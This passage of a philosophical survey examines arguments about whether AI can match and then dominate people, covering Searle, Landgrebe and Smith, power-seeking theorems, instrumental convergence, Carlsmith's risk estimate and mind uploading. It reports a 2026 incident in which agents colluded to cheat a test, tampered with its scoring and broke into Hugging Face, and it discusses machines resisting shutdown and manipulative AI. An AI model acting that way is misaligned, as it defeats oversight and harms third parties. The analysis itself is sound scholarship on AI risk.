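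Searle also pointed out that nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a storm. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that some imitations are the real thing, particularly where information is involved, since a computer that simulates addition does add the numbers. The dispute is therefore about whether simulated understanding is real understanding, in the way that simulated addition is real addition, and tests of behaviour are unlikely to settle it.

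Searle believed that brains are machines and that they think. He accepted the physical claim but rejected functionalism, which shows that one can hold the first without the second. His Chinese room thought experiment also assumes that the room gives excellent answers, so it is not an objection to R2.

Language models have revived this argument. A model passes the Turing Test, roughly, if it converses so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed. *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) describes an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with a linguist and a machine learning theorist, argue that the models already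 have human-level intelligence.

### The mathematics of complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that machines can match people in either capable behaviour or understanding. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that a computer can only carry out a mathematical model, so a machine as intelligent as a person would need a model of the human mind and brain. But they argue that the brain is a complex system, and that no mathematics can model such a system well enough to predict it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a restatement, adds that faster computers wouldn't help because they would still lack the model.

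The argument's main technical claim is that complex systems are not *ergodic*, which means that averages over many cases can mislead about how one case develops. Suppose a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 if a coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The average wealth of a large group of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round and ends up with almost nothing.

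Landgrebe and Smith think language is even harder for machines, because each conversation changes the conditions for the next, leaving no stable source of examples from which a machine could learn what to say.

Rapaport's main reply is that they confuse what cannot be done now with what can never be done. They show at most that mathematicians have no adequate model of complex systems at present. To show that nobody could ever have one, they would need a proof, like Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. Instead they cite the opinions of eminent physicists. They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but no known law rules out such AI in the way that the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

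Rapaport also denies that a machine needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. People get by with partial models of the world, and he thinks they must, because anyone who attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

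Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an approximate model of a complex system diverges from the real system exponentially fast. An error of one part in a million that doubles at every step is as large as the system itself after 20 steps. This makes it very hard to predict what a particular person will say next week. But an emulation doesn't have to keep thinking and acting exactly as the original does. If a woman had missed her train this morning, her thoughts by evening would be quite different, but she would be no less intelligent. A machine only has to think and act within the wide range of ways that people do.

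*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) gives another version of their case, based on what people can do. It argues roughly that no computer can model certain complex systems accurately enough to be reliable, yet people cope with them. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems, so the paper concludes that brains are not computers. The weak point is the assumption that coping requires such a model. A cyclist in city traffic doesn't predict what every driver will do. She watches, makes rough guesses and brakes when she is wrong, and a computer might be able to do the same.

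In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare the best possible computer version of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates only part of the weather. They conclude that machines will never have consciousness or a will. But the comparison gives little reason to doubt that machines could behave capably, because farmers and pilots find forecasts very useful even though they are partial.

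### Whether learning is too hard

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant nearly everything the reductionist wants. They assume that thinking is a form of computation, so that some program does behave as people do. They then argue that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data on what people do in different situations and any learning method she likes, present or future. Her target is very low. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like, a program that picks at random will choose a human-like one 1% of the time. Her program only has to beat chance by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex, and she only has to find such a program some of the time.

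The proof shows that if Dr Ingenia could always succeed, she could also solve a problem already known to be intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow far too fast with its size. The problem gives her examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and asks which of two possibilities is true, with a guarantee that one of them is. Either a short, efficient program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. She could run her learning method on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it did noticeably better than chance, she would know that the perfect program existed. Since nobody can solve this problem efficiently (on standard assumptions in computer science), van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method can't exist.

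They infer that the AI systems companies will build in the next few decades are "decoys", which look human-like until somebody tests them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows examples of any kind. Even if no method can learn from every kind of example, one might still learn from human behaviour, because it has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

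He adds that if the proof worked, replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising objects in photographs" would prove that machines can't learn that either, yet they did more than a decade ago. He claims only that this proof doesn't rule out human-level AI, not that such AI is possible. Repairing the proof, he says, would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

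His criticism seems to succeed. But even a repaired proof would leave R2 largely intact, because it would apply only to machines that behave *like people*. A chess program that never makes human mistakes doesn't behave like a person, yet it beats every human player. A proof of intractability also describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't establish how much is needed at the particular size that human life requires.

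### What machines could do in 2026

Mathematics is where Lucas and Penrose would have expected machines to fall short. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in many of the problems between the two dates and cut the set from 50 to 43. But the errors can't explain most of such a large rise.

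In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer program can check line by line. OpenAI said the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to find any. The manuscripts suggest that Gödel's theorem, though it still applies to these systems, does not in practice keep machines well below the level of human mathematicians.

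ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score came from a different harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test and manages the model's memory.

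| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, the same for every company's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with memory features that OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

Both results date from the same day, so the difference doesn't reflect progress over time. The standard score is the fair one for comparing models, and it is well below what people achieve. The higher score may better indicate what a customer could get done, since companies sell models together with the software around them. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence.

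Conversation is Landgrebe and Smith's main example. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. Persuading a stranger requires some sense of what to say next. Machines have learned to do this surprisingly well, even if there is no stable source of examples from which to learn conversation.

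Longer and more open-ended work has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A different company's model did no better when Kirgis and colleagues tried it on one of the papers. This is a sample of only two papers, and companies have released stronger models since. But OpenAI's own figures from September also suggest that agents have trouble with longer work. A person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

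A machine can score well on short problems and still do poorly on long ones. Suppose a project has 20 steps that all have to be right, and a machine gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes the project correctly only 54% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Checking the work along the way would help, but a person or another machine has to be able to recognise mistakes, which can be the hardest part of research.

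### Results without a copy of the mind

A person can accept all three claims about the mind and still doubt R2, because engineers may fail to build something they know is possible. The sun runs on nuclear fusion, and physicists worked out the main reactions in the 1930s. Engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s, but none yet supplies electricity to the public. Human-level AI could have turned out the same way, and parts of it still might, such as a robot that can look after a frail person at home. Even a machine that matches people may cost too much to replace them.

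Rejecting R1 gives no protection, because a machine can get the same results by a different method. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, and chess programs win by examining millions of positions, which no human player does. Rapaport makes the same point by distinguishing emulating a person, which means reaching her results in the way she does, from simulating her, which means reaching them in any way that works. Even if Searle, Landgrebe and Smith are right that computers understand nothing, and Penrose is right about quantum processes in the brain, no one's job is any safer from a machine that does the work differently.

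The "therefore" in R2 is thus unjustified. The argument needs the premise that people can build machines that match human results in the work that matters, at a cost somebody will pay. In 2026 that was true of many tasks done on a computer, doubtful for long research projects and mostly untested for manual work. How far it holds has to be tested job by job, and a theory of the mind helps very little with that, since a program can replace an accountant just as easily whether she believes she has an immortal soul or thinks she is a machine.

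## From machines that match people to machines that dominate them

An accountant may lose her job to a program, but the program doesn't rule her. Her former employer chose it and can get rid of it. So for the reductionist argument to succeed, machines that match people must go on to surpass them (R3) and displace them (R4), and displacement must end in domination (R5), where machines decide what happens and people cannot reverse it. Moravec's argument about rising prices concerns displacement. Most people who expect domination think that machines will seek power, that competition will favour machines that gain it, or that people will hand power to them.

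### What surpassing people would mean

The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that R3 means anything definite. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that intelligence consists of many abilities that no single ranking covers. He thinks people are wrong to picture it as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, then chimpanzees, then people, and machines soon to climb past. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything physical, and Kelly expects the same to be true of thinking.

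In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, answers that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. A machine can be dangerous without beating people at everything. Carlsmith worries about systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion.

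Kelly also thought that a general-purpose mind could not outperform specialised ones. That claim looks weaker now that a single system, GPT-6 Astra, does well at both research-level mathematics and unfamiliar puzzle games.

He was more convincing when he criticised "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the biologist is, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Power also takes more than intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability as one of six conditions for an AI acting on its own to cause an existential disaster, along with autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards.

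Greater intelligence has not always brought control. Some writers argue that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, and that machines could one day control ours. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

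### Whether machines would want power

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that an intelligent machine would have no drive to take over. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them, any more than horns make an animal want to fight. People link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

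Zador and LeCun also use elephants to argue that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, and they live in close groups without clear hierarchies. The males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't supply goals. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that a machine could seek power without any drive to dominate, because power would help it achieve its other goals. This is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find certain means useful. The means Bostrom lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

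Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It has no fear of death, but it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off and more if it gets extra computers. It might therefore resist being switched off and try to take other people's computers, without any of the instincts that Zador and LeCun had in mind.

Carlsmith thinks such a machine would be a different kind of danger from an ordinary accident, because a machine that needed power for its goal might work against anyone who tried to correct it. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the people cleaning it up.

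### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They describe an agent's situation as a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. They keep the states and actions fixed and ask which actions are best under most ways of assigning rewards.

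In a simplified version of their main example, a robot makes one irreversible first move. It can switch itself off for good, go into a left-hand room with one place to stay, or go into a right-hand room with two. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes, including being switched off, in 24 ways.

| First move | Final places it allows | Assignments in which it is the best move | Average of the best reward it allows |
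| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off | 1 | 6 of 24 | 2.5 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 of 24 | 2.5 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 of 24 | 3.3 |

The robot does best to stay on in 18 of the 24 cases, because it can reach three of the four final places only by staying on. The last column is close to Turner and colleagues' measure of power, which is how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals.

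They prove a general version of this. If one action leads to a copy of all the options another action offers, plus others, it is better under most assignments of reward. For agents that care about their average reward over the very long run, switching off is usually a bad move because it leads to a single state they can never leave. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, a player does better by avoiding the ghosts under most possible scoring rules, not only the real one, because far more can happen to a player who is still alive.

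Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The theorems cover agents that always act in the best possible way, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings. A system's designers choose its rewards and usually try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues also have no formal account of when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power from others.

Seeking power can also hinder an agent's goal, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows. Suppose an action improves the outcome by 20 for a tenth of all possible goals and worsens it by 1 for the rest. The action raises the average outcome by 1.1, so it counts as seeking power, but an agent with a random goal has a 90% chance of being better off without it.

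### From useful to worth pursuing

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will do what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take. A machine whose goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and hoard resources on the way.

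Gallow then tests the claim on agents whose desires are random. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. When the agent has more acts to choose from, or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds that it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open for later.

The last bias matches what Turner and colleagues found. For example, an agent might see ten prizes, one a day, in a game that ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will probably wait.

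But keeping choices open can mean risking death. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also doubts that a world without people would offer more choices, since other people force many choices on us. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", though it contains some truth.

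Other philosophers have gone further. Gallow accepts that agents will often protect their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require this, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the leading accounts of what it is to "promote" a goal don't support the dangerous conclusion either.

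In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) focuses on how much power an agent would seek. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without wiping out all their competitors. Anyone who argues that machines will dominate people has to show that machines would want power enough to take it from everyone permanently.

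Thorstad also objects to counting rewards. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 places to stay and the two rooms still have three in total. By the reasoning behind the table, entering Dreamland is the best move for 97% of assignments, so designers could make most agents harmless just by building it. If a sensible agent would instead regard all 97 places as much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and we can no longer expect agents to avoid "off" just because it is only one state.

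Thorstad raises a related problem for an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In that model, an agent strips a region of its resources if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region. If wrecking the region where people live could lose it at most 10, by its own values, then a gain of 11 elsewhere is enough. Thorstad replies that designers would choose how much the agent values that region and could make the potential loss very large.

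Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that designers aim for good rewards but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. If they are right, the theorems are a reason to avoid careless design. How well companies design their systems is an empirical question.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the incident together, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised channel to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging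 Face.

The investigators read the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Agents most often joined to find out how the test was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and accounts. The agents often tried to make the cheating look legitimate to an automatic scorer, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

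This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had an ordinary goal, to do well on a test, and took access they weren't entitled to because it would help. They didn't need a survival instinct or a wish to rule anyone to do this. So Zador and LeCun may be right that machines have no inborn drive to dominate, but wrong to take much comfort from it. Thorstad's point about degree also holds up, since the summary describes no agent that sought control over people for its own sake, or more access than it judged necessary for the test.

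Not every agent went along. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the same summary with readers' comments, quotes one that judged another agent's actions malicious and decided not to take part. Thorstad complains that theories of power-seeking assume that machines have no moral understanding, and this agent apparently had some. But one refusal among so many agents is poor evidence that such understanding usually restrains them.

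The evidence supports only cautious conclusions about the agents' motives. What a model writes while it works may not be what causes its behaviour. The test involved breaking into computer systems, so agents that broke into an additional one were doing a forbidden version of their assigned work. The investigators labelled the main model, an internal OpenAI model, as highly persistent, and a less persistent model might have given up. They mostly saw data from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI limited what they could examine.

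The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies. METR now wants companies to log these incidents and have the worst ones investigated to find out what "motives" lay behind them and how training produced those motives. METR's *June 2026 progress report* grades incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded the limits its user had set and one for how much it did to avoid detection. The distinction is useful because people can correct an agent that oversteps openly much more easily than one that hides it.

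### Whether competition selects for influence

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on AI systems never having gone through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they are going through it now. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that the biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which is biological.

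- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. AI companies offer many models, which behave differently.
- **Retention.** Later generations inherit characteristics from earlier ones. Developers copy what worked, and often build a new model partly from an old one.
- **Unequal success.** Some variants spread faster than others. Some models gain millions of users and others disappear.

Hendrycks defines a system's fitness as the extent to which it spreads. Being useful increases fitness, but so can undesirable traits, even in a system that doesn't want to spread. For example, a system might influence its users to keep using it or persuade them to recommend it to others. If people reward a system for answers they believe are true, it might learn to give the answers they expect. An AI might also help people build more intelligent systems that nobody can understand, which would leave people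 with less control over the next generation.

A small competitive advantage can make manipulative AI systems the majority if it lasts. Suppose 1% of the AI systems in use are slightly manipulative, and the ratio of manipulative to honest systems grows by 10% in each round of competition. The manipulative ones will be in the majority after 49 rounds. But people can reverse the trend without removing every manipulative system. If buyers and regulators also remove a tenth of them in each round, the ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each time, and the manipulative systems slowly die out.

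But it has to detect the right thing. Buyers and developers sometimes select against agents that take too much authority. A company will probably stop using an agent that deletes its files, and OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face break-in. Manipulation is harder to notice, and some people like it, judging by the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied. A regulator could measure manipulation that individual users miss, much as food inspectors test for bacteria that customers can't taste.

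A thing can also spread widely without dominating anyone. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird because people like to eat them, and wheat covers a large part of the world's farmland because people sow it. Butler described machines similarly in his 1863 letter, as surviving by being useful to man. As long as people choose which AI systems to copy, they are breeding AI, and they can breed it to be helpful or aggressive, as they have done with dogs.

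Hendrycks's argument becomes much stronger if people stop choosing which AI systems to use. AI agents might come to choose the software that a company buys, or to design and test their own successors. The systems that spread would then be those that suited other AI systems. Even if people keep choosing, competition for attention could favour products that they find hard to stop using, so selection seems more likely to produce dependence than domination.

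### Handing over authority

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was a materialist who held that a mind is built entirely out of parts that understand nothing. He accepted R1 and thought a machine more intelligent than people was possible in principle. But in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, an essay for the website Edge, he treated the fear of machines seizing power as a distraction from the real danger, which he thought was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

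Dennett saw this happening through a series of sensible decisions. It makes sense to do large sums on a calculator, which is faster than working on paper and almost never wrong. A satellite navigation system tracks its user's location more accurately than she can. If a machine diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who ignores it and misdiagnoses a patient can expect a malpractice suit. Dennett didn't object to this as long as people didn't overestimate what the machines understood and kept up their own skills. But people have credited computers with understanding since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA imitated conversation.

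A numerical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a patient either has a disease or doesn't, a machine gets 95% of diagnoses right, a doctor gets 85% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right 77% of the time, so the doctor does better to defer to it. But if the hospital asks a second, equally good doctor to settle each disagreement, it gets 96.5% of all diagnoses right, which is better than the machine alone.

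| Share each doctor gets right | Machine alone | Machine and doctor, with a second doctor to settle disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 95% | 96.5% |
| 75% | 95% | 91.9% |

If the doctors rely on the machine until they get only 75% right, consulting them makes the results worse. The hospital then has good reason to stop asking them, so they get even less practice. The machine hasn't improved, but nobody is left who can usefully correct it. If it later starts to make mistakes, perhaps because a new disease has appeared, the hospital may be slow to find out.

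This closely resembles the dependence argument. When machines decide well (D1), people hand decisions over to them (D2), until stopping would do too much harm (D4). Dennett shared Kaczynski's worry without expecting machines to want anything, so a reductionist can reject takeover and still fear dependence. Dennett also thought a collapse of the internet could cause a disastrous panic within days.

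Deference could in principle end in domination too. Even a machine with no aims would dominate people if everyone followed its decisions and nobody could still decide without it. Competition would add pressure to defer, as it does in gradual disempowerment. But people who hand over a decision can usually attach conditions. The hospital could test its doctors without the machine every year, keep their skills above the level needed for their advice to help, and give them the final say in disputed cases.

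In the July incident, OpenAI's agents took authority that nobody had given them, whereas Dennett feared that people would give machines too much. Keeping one's skills is a good defence against the danger Dennett feared, but it does little to prevent incidents like July's, which call for limits on what machines can access.

### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith tried to estimate the likelihood of domination by breaking the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first requires AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and are very capable at tasks that bring power. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and use them.

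The third premise is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of these systems will then seek power on a scale that causes, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss would be an existential catastrophe.

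He estimated each probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises were true, then multiplied them. These were his figures in April 2021.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% |
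| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Domination in the sense used here needs only the first five premises, so the relevant figure is 5.4%. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. In May 2022 he added that it had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for each premise. Both numbers are what one careful person believed at the time.

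The events of 2026 have changed the likelihood of the first premise most. Besides the gains in mathematics and persuasion, METR's June report describes agents that can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. They still struggle with long, open-ended projects, so the premise is not settled, but its probability by 2070 now looks far higher than 65%. If the first premise were certain and nothing else changed, the final product would be 7.9%. Treating the second premise as certain too, which is reasonable given how much companies spend on building such systems, would raise the product to 9.9%.

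The July incident bears on the third and fourth premises. It shows that a leading company failed to build agents that stayed within their limits, and that agents will gain unauthorised access to reach a goal. But the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and OpenAI stopped the agents. The incident is weak evidence about the fifth premise, because the agents weren't trying to keep people from regaining control of anything important.

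Multiplying can give badly wrong answers when premises are correlated, meaning that one is more likely to be true if another is. Suppose nobody knows whether making AI safe is hard or easy, and the chances are equal. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 are each 90% likely. If it is easy, they are each 10% likely. Taken separately, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three hold is 36.5%:

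½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365

The correct calculation multiplies 50%, 82% and 89%, rather than 50% three times. If premise 3 is true, AI safety is probably hard, so premise 4 becomes 82% likely. If both are true, premise 5 is 89% likely. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities like these, so his method is sound. But it is difficult to apply, because a person who doubts the early premises may struggle to seriously imagine that they are all true.

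Correlation can also work in the other direction. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, governments would probably take the danger much more seriously, which would make the fifth premise less likely. The companies' pauses in 2026 are a mild example of people reacting to a warning.

The estimate also depends on the number of premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently and includes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training. Six premises at 80% each give a combined probability of 26%, while twelve give 7%. Somebody who wants a low estimate can keep dividing the argument into more steps, unless they raise each step's probability to reflect how little it adds.

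Finally, Carlsmith's figure covers only one way of losing control, in which machines seek power that nobody meant them to have. Selection and deference could lead to domination even if no machine sought such power. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to domination, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%. Sienicki and Sienicki reject using the same multiplication for every route, since autonomy may be essential to one and hardly matter in another. They also warn that the same institutions may be responsible for both preventing a disaster and recovering from it. A government that no longer understood its AI systems well enough to notice a problem would probably also be bad at fixing it, so the chance of it failing at both is higher than multiplying the two separate chances would suggest.

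## How far the future would differ from the present: competing accounts

Carlsmith treated the permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe. Hans Moravec expected people to lose much more than power, and he welcomed the prospect because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. So people who agree about what machines will do can still disagree about whether the future would continue human life or break with it. They also disagree about what would happen to anyone who wanted to opt out.

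### Succession and merger

In *Mind Children*, which The New Atlantis quotes, Moravec described a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Human bodies would disappear, and eventually so would anything shaped like them. He imagined a "bush robot" whose fingers branch repeatedly into smaller fingers, until the smallest are about a thousandth of a millimetre long. In the end, one civilisation would spread outward from the sun and turn lifeless matter into mind. Moravec saw this as a continuation because the machines would inherit human culture, as children do.

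People who stayed biological would be like elderly parents, living for a while on taxes paid by the robots. Joy quotes Moravec's view that humanity's main job in this century would be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries" by passing laws requiring them to be nice.

Kurzweil wanted people to become the machines. They would send virtual copies of themselves to several meetings at once, and later have their brains scanned and run as software, with backups. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he forecast that by 2099 people without implants would be unable to converse meaningfully with people who had them. Anyone who refused implants would miss nearly everything people said, a much greater exclusion than missing the plans friends make in a group chat. No implant yet improves a healthy person's thinking, so the forecast remains a guess.

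### Whether a person is a pattern

Both men promised that people could survive the change, and both promises relied on the same view of what a person is. Moravec held that he was the pattern and process in his head and body, whatever material carried them. He wrote that he would be preserved if the pattern was, and he called the rest "jelly."

Moravec's claim has some support, since a person's body replaces much of its material over the years and she remains the same person. But it goes further than functionalism, which is only the view that a machine organised like a woman's brain would have mental states like hers. Moravec had to show that the machine would be *her*. Otherwise, destroying her brain could still destroy her, just as burning one copy of a novel destroys a book even if another copy contains the same story.

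Suppose a clinic scans a woman's brain without harming it and starts the copy on Monday. She walks home, and on Tuesday both she and the copy remember her childhood and claim her house. If a car kills her on Wednesday, Moravec's principle implies that she has survived, because the pattern still exists in the copy. That would probably not comfort her much if she knew she was about to die.

Moravec's own example avoids having two claimants to being the original person. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain a thin layer at a time, checking at each step that the patient noticed no difference. If the surgeon kept the layers and later put them back together, there would again be two claimants, so the fact that the patient never seems to die during the operation doesn't by itself show that he survives.

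The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted cases like these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that being the same person matters less than people think. He argued that what matters is that somebody later has the right kind of mental connection to us. This is a respectable position, but if it is right, Moravec is offering us a very close successor rather than immortality.

An experiment could not settle the question, because the copy would sincerely report that the transfer had worked whether or not the original had survived. If Moravec was wrong about patterns, machines could still succeed people, but they would be replacing us instead of preserving us.

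### Rubin's reply

In The New Atlantis in 2003, the political scientist Charles Rubin answered Moravec and Kurzweil, whom he called "extinctionists". He asked whether the future they described would be good for us, and whether there would be any "us" in it. He didn't claim that their machines were impossible, because that would be a bet on the limits of human ingenuity.

Rubin thought Moravec had treated the body as trivial. A man of 45 is not quite who he was at 16, partly because ageing has changed what he wants and what he owes to other people. Becoming a machine would change him far more, because he would think much faster, forget nothing and have different senses. The closest comparison Rubin could find was between an adult and the baby he once was, whom he knows only from photographs and what other people have told him.

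The comparison also supports the opposing view. Hardly anyone thinks that growing up kills the baby, so great change and lost memories can't be enough to end a person. Rubin's argument is stronger if read as a point about judgement. A baby can't tell whether adult life will be good, and we may be no better able to judge life as a machine.

Moravec and Kurzweil made their future attractive by promising things that humans want, such as long life, perfect health and endless pleasure. These desires come from having bodies that fail, and the machines would have no such bodies. Rubin thought we would probably be as terrified by Moravec's world as one of our distant lemur-like ancestors would be by a modern city. These points remove the main reason for thinking the machines' world would be better *for us*, though they don't show that it would be worse than ours.

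Moravec conceded much of this. He called the immortality he envisioned a "temporary defense" and expected people to discard old parts of themselves to keep up with competitors, until external challenges had changed everyone completely. At best, their present memories would be kept in a dusty archive.

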